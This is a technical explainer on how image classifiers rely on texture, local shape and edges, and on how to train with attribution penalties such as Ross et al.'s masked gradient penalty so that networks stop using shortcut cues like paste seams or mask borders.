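### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use the overall shape of an object. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 that looks at an image only through small square patches. It computes the evidence $e_c(x_p)$ for class $c$ from each patch $x_p$ separately, and averages over all $N$ patches:

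$$f_c(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}e_c(x_p)$$

The arrangement of the patches doesn't matter, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

Using patches of 17 pixels from ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, the network included the correct category in its top five answers 80.5 per cent of the time, about the level of AlexNet. Patches of 33 pixels raised this to 87.6 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0 per cent for patches of 9 pixels and 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

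A BagNet's score is the average of its evidence map, so the map needs no baseline or gradient, and its bright regions show where the network found evidence. In ten randomly chosen test images, Brendel and Bethge found most of the evidence around the shapes of objects or on distinctive details such as the glowing borders of a pumpkin. Backgrounds, such as a forest behind a deer, contributed little. At least for this kind of network, a bright outline can therefore mark evidence the network used.

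However, the map is exact only for whole patches. A 33-pixel patch on the duck's outline also contains feathers and water, and the map doesn't separate their effects from the outline's. The 33-pixel BagNet mistook a photograph of a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the most predictive patches showed the apple-like edges of some cucumber pieces. VGG-16 also misclassified the photograph. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold up their catch for the camera.

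Ordinary networks seem to depend on many of the same patches as BagNets. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into 784 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, masked the 100 ranked most important, and measured the probability a network still assigned to its original answer. ResNet-50's probability fell to 0.26 when a 17-pixel BagNet chose the squares. It fell only to 0.49 when integrated gradients chose them and to 0.53 when the input gradient did, although both methods used ResNet-50's own weights. Masks create new edges, but they did so whichever method chose the squares.

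### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three criticisms of the cat-and-elephant experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of contour. Style transfer spread the textures over the background, so the texture category covered more of the image than the shape category did. People answered by clicking on category icons, which were silhouettes and may have biased them towards shape.

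A forced choice between two cues also measures which one wins, and a classifier might need the losing cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, giving squares about 37 pixels wide.
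- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only when their values are similar, so that it smooths surfaces but largely keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

The experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

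| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6 | 42.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
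| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but only 28 per cent after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The finer shuffle was also the change that reduced people's accuracy the most, though they kept 76 per cent of it.

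The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, but the second network trained for longer and with heavier augmentation (random alterations of the training images). It kept 62 per cent after the finer shuffle. Newer training didn't help every design this much, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 stayed below 25 per cent. The last four rows are transformers, which exchange information between distant parts of an image. The plain vision transformer (ViT) did only about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, so being a transformer isn't enough to do better. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, came closest to people.

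Part of the loss came from lower confidence. When Burgert and colleagues accepted a network's top answer regardless of its probability, the standard ResNet-50's score on the finer shuffle rose from 28 to 36 per cent, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65 to 75 per cent.

Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row, because every network faced the same altered images but the alterations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left 52 per cent of the texture in place, while the finer shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Some of the gap between 80 and 28 could be because the shuffle was a stronger alteration. Burgert and colleagues say their changes reduce a cue without eliminating it, but they don't adjust for the difference in strength. Texture also looked more important across all 1,000 ImageNet categories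 than in the smaller test. A ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the average category when the filter weakened texture, and 24 per cent after the finer shuffle.

The cues a classifier relies on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five aerial or satellite datasets. Compared with networks for everyday photographs, the medical networks relied more on colour and the aerial and satellite networks relied more on texture. A developer working on tissue slides therefore can't assume that the classifier's main cue is local shape.

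### What local shape has to do with edges

Burgert and colleagues measured how much shape each alteration destroyed in two ways. They applied a Sobel filter to the original and altered images and compared the results, and they correlated the two images' brightness gradients. "Shape" in their validation therefore means edges in their original places.

Shuffling moves edges without erasing them. A 37-pixel square that contains part of the duck's neck still contains it after the move, but the contour now stops at the square's border. The finer shuffle therefore destroys the way edges join up over distances of a few dozen pixels. The exceptions, including zebra, spider's web and stone wall, are consistent with this reading. Reliance on local shape was unusually low for these categories. All three are full of edges, but their patterns repeat and so remain after a shuffle.

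This also removes much of the apparent conflict with BagNets. A BagNet ignores the arrangement of its patches, but those patches overlap, and many will straddle a cut when the image is shuffled. A 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel square in only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, so fewer than 2 per cent of the windows stay intact, compared with about a third for 75-pixel squares. Even a BagNet could therefore lose much of its accuracy under the finer shuffle, so a large drop doesn't show that a network assembles whole objects.

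The results of Geirhos and colleagues and those of Burgert and colleagues conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest. The wrinkles in elephant skin are edges, but Geirhos and colleagues count such small, repeated structure as texture. Burgert and colleagues object that it carries local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies heavily on small arrangements of edges and much less on the outline of the whole object.

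None of the four alterations removes only edges, and the closest to a direct test is a control experiment. Shuffling creates false edges where unrelated squares meet, and these alone might have caused the drop in accuracy. To check this, Burgert and colleagues copied only the seams, two pixels wide, from a shuffled image onto the intact original. The table again gives the percentage of accuracy that remained.

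| | Seams only, 4 by 4 | Full shuffle, 4 by 4 | Seams only, 8 by 8 | Full shuffle, 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87.0 | 83.7 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

The full shuffle always reduced accuracy more than the seams alone, so the seams don't explain the main result. Still, adding only the seams of an 8 by 8 grid, which cover about 12 per cent of the pixels, cut the accuracy of both ResNet-50s by nearly half. Some of that loss probably comes from the lines interrupting real contours. ConvNeXtV2 lost only 9 per cent, so not all convolutional networks are this sensitive to false edges.

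### Seams and mask borders

The clearest candidates for an edge-based shortcut are edges that come from the making of the dataset.

Suppose a developer has no photographs of ducks on grass, so they cut ducks out of lake scenes and paste them onto lawns. Each pasted duck has a seam where the cut-out meets the grass. If no landbird in the training set has a seam, every image with a seam shows a waterbird, and the classifier may learn the seam more easily than the shape of a bill. It could then do well on pasted test images but fail on unedited photographs of ducks on lawns, which have no seam. The problem is worse for object detectors, which also have to locate the object, because if all their training objects are pasted, seams appear around every object and nowhere else.

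The developer could vary the seams by pasting the same duck in the same place several times, once each with a hard cut, a blurred border and colours matched across the seam. No single type of seam would then be associated with the label. However, the classifier could still use the presence of a seam to identify the duck, so the developer should also paste in landbirds and irrelevant objects with the same types of seam. The balanced watermark in the experiment by Clark and colleagues worked in the same way.

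In a real case, it is much less clear whether the edge was a shortcut. Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, trained networks to tell the time of day from a photograph of a plant. This is regression, not classification, because the output is a point on a 24-hour clock. Everything in the images except the plant was masked to black. On held-out images, four networks were wrong by 1.30 to 1.48 hours on average, compared with 2.32 hours for always answering with the mean time.

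Between 25 and 39 per cent of the attribution fell on a band along the border of the plant's mask. Zaqy and Bent suspected a shortcut, because the border varies with the camera angle, which varies with the time of day. But these percentages are hard to interpret because the band is large relative to the plant. It extends 6 pixels to either side of the border, and the plant fills only about 1.3 per cent of an average image. If the plant were a single disc in an image 224 pixels wide, the band would have nearly five times the area of the interior. Leaves are thinner than discs, and the band completely covers any leaf less than about 12 pixels wide, so all attribution on such a leaf counts as attribution on the border.

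As a control, Zaqy and Bent retrained a network on images with heavily softened edges. Its error was 1.29 hours, compared with 1.41 with sharp edges, so a network doesn't need the sharp edge to do the task. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the difference is too small to suggest that softening helped. Retraining also can't show whether the first network used the sharp edge, because the second could have found another cue once that edge was gone.

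The attribution maps did get worse at identifying the pixels that affected the prediction. Zaqy and Bent call the result ambiguous because softening removes the mask's artificial border but also blurs the leaves' real margins, which could show how the leaves are angled. To separate the two effects, they would need a test that changes the mask's border without changing the leaves, and they haven't built one.

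### When edges are the more reliable cue

Rain, noise and poor contrast can obscure fine texture while leaving an object's contours recognisable. A classifier that relies on contours might therefore be more robust, in which case a penalty on edges would tend to make it less so.

Results with the stylised ImageNet offer some support for this. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained on ordinary ImageNet, on the stylised version, and on both together. They tested the models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption such as noise, blur and snow. The table gives the corruption errors, where lower is better.

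| Training images | Average over 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Low contrast | Defocus blur | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Stylised | 77.3 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| Both | 69.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

Training on both sets reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions. After further training on ordinary images, a network trained this way was also slightly more accurate than the original on clean photographs (76.7 per cent against 76.1). Using it as the starting point for an object detector raised the detection score from 70.7 to 75.1.

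But the network trained only on stylised images, which chose shape 81 per cent of the time, was no more robust on average than the ordinary network. It handled noise and low contrast better but blur much worse. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a reliance on sharp edges may be one reason, which would make sense because blurring flattens the steps in brightness that produce edges. Whether edges are the more reliable cue therefore depends on how the image is degraded.

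Stylised training is also an indirect test, because it makes texture useless without adding any edges. Burgert and colleagues list more direct attempts to gain robustness by strengthening shape or suppressing texture, including edge encoding and shape-focused augmentation. They also cite Mummadi and colleagues (2021) for the point that stylisation may improve robustness whether or not it increases shape bias, and Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) for the finding that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises. The gains in the table may therefore owe more to the variety of the training images than to edges, but they are still no reason to treat edges in general as a harmful cue.

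### Which edges to suppress

Only edges that act as shortcuts are worth suppressing. The obvious candidates are paste seams, mask borders, and the lettering in watermarks and signatures.

An edge detector can't distinguish the edges of the duck's bill from edges created by pasting or by the background. A developer therefore needs other information, such as where the pasting software left seams, or which edges change when the same bird appears in front of a different background.

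The duck's outline is a harder case, because the bird's shape and its contrast with the water occupy the same pixels. Suppressing everything along the outline would weaken the useful shape cue as well as the doubtful contrast cue. Training on photographs of ducks against many backgrounds would vary the contrast but not the body's shape, so it would discourage only the reliance on contrast with water, which fails when the duck is on a lawn.

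## How is a penalty on attributions trained, and how can it be aimed at edges?

Suppose the developer has found that the bird classifier really does depend on the contrast between feathers and water, and has no way of getting photographs of ducks on lawns. One remaining option is to change the training loss. Erion and colleagues write the general form as

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal L(\theta;X,y)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big)$$

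Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual classification loss on images $X$ with labels $y$, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. $\Phi$ is the set of attribution maps the network produces with those weights, $\Omega$ turns the maps into a single number, and $\lambda$ sets how much that number counts. $\Omega$ can be any differentiable function, such as the total variation of the maps or, for the developer's purpose, the amount of attribution that falls on edges.

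### One training step

With the input gradient as the attribution method, a training step goes like this:

1. The network computes class scores for a batch of images, and from them the classification loss.
2. A backward pass from the score to the pixels gives the attribution map.
3. The function $\Omega$ turns the map into a penalty.
4. The software differentiates the loss plus the penalty with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way downhill.

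The unusual part is the last step. The attribution is already a derivative, so the software has to differentiate a derivative. For a penalty on squared input gradients, the result for one weight $\theta_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2=2\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial x_i}$$

The last factor is a second derivative, which measures how much the gradient at pixel $i$ would change if weight $j$ changed. There is one such factor for every pair of pixel and weight, so software computes the sum without listing them all. It does this by running backpropagation through the backward pass, a technique that Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 as double backpropagation.

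A network with one hidden ReLU unit shows why the penalty can fail to train a bias. Let $f(x)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, with $x=1$, $w=1$, $b=0.5$ and $v=2$. The unit is active, so the input gradient is $vw=2$ and the squared penalty is 4. The penalty's derivative is $2vw^2=4$ for $v$ and $2v^2w=8$ for $w$, so training will shrink both. The derivative for $b$ is zero, even though lowering $b$ below −1 would switch the unit off and remove the penalty. This is because a ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. With a smooth activation function, the slope changes gradually, so the derivative for $b$ can be nonzero.

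So a ReLU removes part of the training signal but not all of it. How much this matters seems to depend on the strength of the penalty. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised the gradient at every pixel to protect ImageNet classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network. They trained three versions of a ResNet-50 with the same strong penalty, one with ReLU and two with smooth activation functions (GeLU and SiLU). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

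| Activation function | Unaltered photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |

The ReLU network was capable of better, since it reached 59.46 and 31.60 per cent when trained on attacked images instead. The penalty also needed a small learning rate at the start and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. But ReLU networks can learn from gentler penalties, as several experiments below show.

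### What the extra derivative costs

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network for an ordinary training step and five for a step with a gradient penalty. On their hardware a batch took 0.75 seconds without the penalty and 1.85 seconds with it, about two and a half times as long.

Integrated gradients take far more compute because they need a gradient at many points along the path from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 points. Erion and colleagues cite Liu and Avci's finding that training with integrated gradients can take up to 30 times longer than ordinary training, even when gradients flow back through only part of the network.

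Expected gradients take less computation because they are an average over random draws, and training can use one draw per step. At each step, the software picks one other training image as the baseline and one random point on the path, then estimates the attribution roughly with one extra gradient call. Erion and colleagues found a single draw to be enough in their image experiments, because the errors average out over many steps.

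Errors from using one draw per step don't average out completely if the penalty squares the attributions. In the earlier two-pixel model, $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$, the second pixel's attribution was −1 with a black baseline and +1 with a white one, so its expected-gradients attribution was zero. With one draw per step, the squared attribution is 1 every time. The penalty applied in training therefore differs from the one in the formula, and it would shrink the second pixel's weight even though its expected-gradients attribution is already zero. That might help, since the pixel does affect the output.

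### Marking the wrong reasons

The first penalty of this kind for neural networks came from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the pixels that should not matter. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and the loss is

$$\sum_n\sum_k -y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

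The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The second term penalises input gradients, but only on marked pixels. The third keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

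They differentiated the sum of the log probabilities over all classes because this worked best in practice. With two classes, that derivative equals $(1-2p)$ times the derivative of the difference between the two class scores, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The penalty is therefore zero at $p=0.5$, however strongly a marked pixel affects the scores, and takes effect only once the network favours one class.

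In their main image test, Ross and colleagues added a decoy, a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels, to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small ReLU network scored 96 per cent on test images without decoys. With decoys, it scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent on the test. When they marked the squares in the mask and retrained, test accuracy returned to the level reached without decoys.

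A smaller experiment showed that the penalty can change which rule a network learns. In images of 5 by 5 pixels, two rules separated the classes equally well: the four corners had the same colour, or the three middle pixels of the top row had different colours. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corners, it learned the top-row rule, and over a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both. Marking 50 images, 0.2 per cent of the data, was enough, provided every batch included some of them.

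The usual way to choose $\lambda_1$, picking the value with the best accuracy on held-out images, fails when those images contain the same shortcut. Anyone who penalises edges will have this problem, since ducks in the held-out photographs are on water too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal in size. In their test, an error of a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger value outweighed the classification loss and left the network's predictions no better than chance.

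The mask can also be generated automatically. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On the decoy digits, one round of this restored the lost accuracy. An edge detector could also generate masks.

### Scoring groups of pixels

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoided the second derivative by using a different attribution method, contextual decomposition. It splits the class scores into two parts,

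$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$$

where $\beta$ is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and $\gamma$ is everything else. The method carries the split forward through the network layer by layer, so the group's contribution is ready when the forward pass ends. The penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and a target, which is zero for a group that shouldn't matter. Since $\beta$ isn't a derivative, ordinary backpropagation can handle it.

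The researchers tried this on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained a coloured patch stuck to the skin, so a network could use the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. They used a program to find the patches by colour, then trained the last layers of a VGG-16 in four ways. The table gives the AUROC as a fraction, so 0.5 is chance.

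| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Masked gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gain is small, and half of it could be had by just leaving out the images with patches. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try few settings.

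Both the standard network and the penalised one also used a cue that nobody had marked, a ruler beside the lesion. By a rough count, rulers appeared in 13 per cent of the malignant images and 5 per cent of the benign ones. Likewise, a network penalised for using the developer's duck outlines could still use the colour of the water.

A second experiment bears more directly on edges. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours for the test. Test accuracy was 0.2 per cent with both standard training and the masked gradient penalty, and 10 per cent, which is chance, with expected gradients. Contextual decomposition reached 31 per cent by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which carry only colour, but not that of groups of pixels, which can carry shape. An edge is also a relation between pixels. An attribution map gives each pixel one score,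 so it can't separate the step in brightness at the duck's outline from the colour of the feathers there, and a penalty on the outline pixels discourages the use of both.

#### The dispute over speed

Rieger and colleagues describe their contextual decomposition method as often far faster and lighter on memory than gradient penalties, and they left expected gradients out of the skin experiment because they considered it too slow. Erion and colleagues reran the comparison on the skin images while training all of VGG-16, and found that both expected gradients and the masked gradient penalty ran faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition. They attribute the original advantage to Rieger and colleagues having frozen the early layers and computed those layers' outputs in advance.

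Rieger and colleagues' figures for the decoy digits, where they trained the whole network, partly support this. The masked gradient penalty was faster than contextual decomposition and expected gradients were slightly slower, but both used less memory.

| Training | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Masked gradient penalty | 11.2 | 0.046 |
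| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |

Erion and colleagues accept that contextual decomposition will probably be faster when a developer needs scores for only a few groups of pixels and retrains only part of a suitable network. A developer can meet the first condition by treating all the edge pixels in an image as one group. The second is harder to meet because freezing the early layers leaves their edge filters unchanged, so only the later layers can learn to ignore those filters' outputs.

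### Boxes around the right reasons

Small digits and last-layer training say little about large photographs. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared penalties on two standard photograph collections, VOC and COCO. Their annotations were boxes around the objects, so they marked where the classifier should look. They tested four penalties:

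- **Energy** rewards the share of positive attribution inside the box.
- **L1** pulls the map towards an even glow inside the box and darkness outside.
- **Per-pixel cross-entropy** raises attribution inside the box and ignores the rest.
- **RRR\*** squares the attribution outside the box, as Ross and colleagues did, but works with any attribution method.

With $M_i=1$ inside the box and $A_i^+$ for positive attribution, the energy loss is

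$$-\frac{\sum_i M_iA_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+}$$

It gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of attribution inside the box, while L1 made the bright region match the box's area most closely. The best pixel-level share was 55.8 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 using gradient times input, and 71.7 per cent for a B-cos network, which builds its explanations into its own computation. The B-cos network also classified better at that setting, with an F1 score (which combines missed objects and false alarms) of 79.4 against 69.0.

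Boxes on just 25 VOC images, 1 per cent of the training set, raised the share by up to 23 points and lowered F1 by 0.3. Overall, though, accuracy tended to fall somewhat as attribution became better placed. Rao and colleagues point out that context that helps in training also helps on test images of the same kind.

Rao and colleagues tested separately whether behaviour improved, using the waterbird task itself. In their training images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. In the test images, half the waterbirds were on land and half the landbirds were on water. They put boxes on 1 per cent of the training images. Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024), in a reproducibility study that borrows the original title, wrote their own code for this experiment and ran it once, whereas Rao and colleagues averaged four runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

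| | Waterbirds on land, original | Waterbirds on land, rerun | All birds, original | All birds, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.4 | 40.5 | 68.7 | 65.4 |
| Energy | 56.1 | 55.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| L1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

The two sets of results agree well, and the gain for waterbirds on land is real. But with only two classes, 56 per cent accuracy is barely better than guessing, and the networks still relied heavily on the background.

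Sauter and colleagues confirmed most of the claims they could test, though they reran only 18 of 480 penalised configurations, and only on COCO. In their runs, RRR\* gave no consistent gain at the last layer, and training with per-pixel cross-entropy failed for numerical reasons. They also found that the share of attribution inside the box rose with the box's size (correlation 0.82). A share of attribution on edges would have the same bias, because a picture of reeds has more edge pixels than a picture of open sky.

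Applying the penalty at an intermediate layer can speed up training, but this probably won't work for edges because maps from deeper layers are coarser. Rao and colleagues sped up training by a factor of 1.7 this way, with little loss. In a ResNet-50 with images 224 pixels wide, though, the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a cell that contains the duck's outline also contains much of the duck.

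### Gradients that stay small nearby

All the gradient penalties so far use the gradient at the unmodified image. They would not penalise the saturated function from the first section, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, at $x=2$, where its gradient is zero even though its output depends on the input.

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient found anywhere near the image. Their mask $m$ marks irrelevant pixels, as in the work of Ross and colleagues, and only those pixels may vary:

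$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|_2$$

In the saturated example, a search range $\epsilon$ greater than 1 would reach the region where the gradient is 1, so the penalty would no longer be zero. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a deep network, but it can be approximated in three ways. One method samples random changes and keeps the worst, another climbs step by step towards the worst change, and the third computes a guaranteed upper bound. The bound needs only two forward and two backward passes per image, but it becomes too loose for networks as large as ResNet-18.

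The table shows each classifier's accuracy on the group of test images where it did worst, for decoy digits, skin lesions with patches, and photographs of plants.

| Training | Decoy digits | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.39 | 51.66 | 52.53 |
| Masked gradient penalty | 85.43 | 63.00 | 64.80 |
| Robust penalty, random sampling | 88.92 | 78.15 | 66.45 |
| Robust penalty, step-by-step search | 89.51 | 66.65 | 79.20 |
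| Robust penalty, guaranteed bound | 94.70 | 71.52 | 82.25 |

The older penalty helped the worst-performing group in all three cases, but on skin lesions it cut average accuracy from 82.02 to 72.53 per cent, whereas random sampling raised it to 87.28. No version of the robust penalty performed best in every case. Some of the plant results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20.6 points for the older penalty and 29.2 for random sampling.

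Ghitu and colleagues also damaged the masks on purpose. Enlarging them did the most harm and shrinking them did very little. Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by up to 50 per cent and saw almost no effect with the energy loss. The two results are compatible because a box marks pixels that the network may use, so enlarging it only lets the network use more background. A mask of irrelevant pixels, like an edge mask, marks pixels that the network must not use, so enlarging it rules out some of the evidence that the network needs.

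### Putting an edge map in place of the mask

To aim a penalty at edges, the developer can keep the form used by Ross and colleagues and let an edge detector supply the mask. Let $E_i(x)$ be 1 on edge pixels and 0 elsewhere, or any value in between, and let $\phi_i(x)$ be the attribution of pixel $i$. The edge-weighted penalty gives the loss

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i E_i(x)\,\phi_i(x)^2}{\sum_i E_i(x)}$$

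Dividing by the total edge weight stops images with many edges from dominating. Because the edge map doesn't depend on the network's weights, the detector doesn't need to be differentiable, and the developer can compute every map once and store it. (If training crops or flips an image, it has to crop or flip the map as well.)

A network can lower this penalty by shrinking all its attributions, on edges and elsewhere. The alternative is to turn the energy loss round and penalise the share of attribution that falls on edges:

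$$\frac{\sum_i E_i(x)\,|\phi_i(x)|}{\sum_i|\phi_i(x)|}$$

Shrinking all attributions by the same factor leaves the outline's share of the total unchanged. But a network can reduce that share by adding attribution in the sky, without using the outline any less.

The edge detector can be a Sobel filter, which marks every sharp change in brightness, including ripples and the barring on feathers, or a learned detector, which is trained to reproduce outlines that people have drawn. *FINED* (2020) describes one such learned detector and averages the drawings of several people, so each pixel gets a value between 0 and 1. That value could serve directly as $E_i$.

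A low edge-detection threshold marks faint texture and noise as edges, while a high one misses low-contrast outlines, such as a gull against an overcast sky. FINED drops weak edges and estimates that edge pixels make up about 10 per cent of a typical image.

A network can easily evade a penalty that covers only a one-pixel-wide edge map. In the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the Sobel filter marks the third and fourth pixels. A network that subtracts the second pixel from the fifth still gets the full step of 40, with no attribution on either marked pixel. Widening the penalised band prevents this, but the band soon covers much of the image. If one-pixel-wide lines make up 10 per cent of the image, adding one pixel on each side could bring the total to 30 per cent, and adding two could bring it to 50. The results of Ghitu and colleagues suggest that too wide a band does more harm than too narrow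 a one.

A weight that fades with distance is a compromise. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) uses one for a different purpose, to steer changes to an image towards its edges when searching for changes that alter a classifier's answer. With $D(i)$ for the distance from pixel $i$ to the nearest edge, it sets

$$\alpha(i)=\alpha_{\min}+(1-\alpha_{\min})\exp\left(-\frac{D(i)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

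With $\tau=2$ pixels and $\alpha_{\min}$ close to zero, the weight is 1 on the edge, 0.61 two pixels away, 0.14 at four pixels and 0.01 at six.

**All edges or object boundaries.** To mark only object boundaries, the developer needs outlines of the objects. *Multi Receptive Field Network for Semantic Segmentation* (2020) creates a band around these outlines by applying a Sobel filter to the hand-labelled regions instead of the photograph, then summing the result over a square window and capping the total. The paper uses the band to make errors near boundaries count for more, whereas the developer would use it to discourage reliance on boundaries. In the duck example, a boundary map would spare the feather pattern and the ripples but penalise the shape of the bill. A map of all edges would penalise everything except smooth surfaces. Neither map isolates the contrast between the duck and the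 water, so known seams and lettering remain better targets.

### An example with two cues

A linear model shows what such a penalty can do at best. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and suppose there are two cues, one from edges and one from the interior of the object, both exactly equal to the label. The model's output is $w_e$ times the edge cue plus $w_i$ times the interior cue. With a squared loss and a small ridge penalty of 0.01 on both weights, training minimises

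$$(1-w_e-w_i)^2+0.01\,(w_e^2+w_i^2)$$

The two weights come out equal, at $1/2.01=0.4975$. Now add an edge penalty of $0.09\,w_e^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$1-w_e-w_i=0.10\,w_e=0.01\,w_i$$

so the interior weight has to be ten times the edge weight. The table also shows what happens to an image with label +1 when its edge cue flips to −1, as it might when the duck leaves the water.

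| Cues available | Edge penalty | Edge weight | Interior weight | Normal output | Output with edge cue flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | none | 0.4975 | 0.4975 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.811 |
| Edge only | none | 0.990 | none | 0.990 | −0.990 |
| Edge only | 0.09 | 0.909 | none | 0.909 | −0.909 |

When the edge and the interior are equally good cues, a mild penalty moves almost all the weight to the interior while barely worsening the fit, and the model now classifies the flipped image correctly. If the edge is the only cue, its weight falls only from 0.990 to 0.909. The model classifies exactly as before and is wrong on every flipped image.

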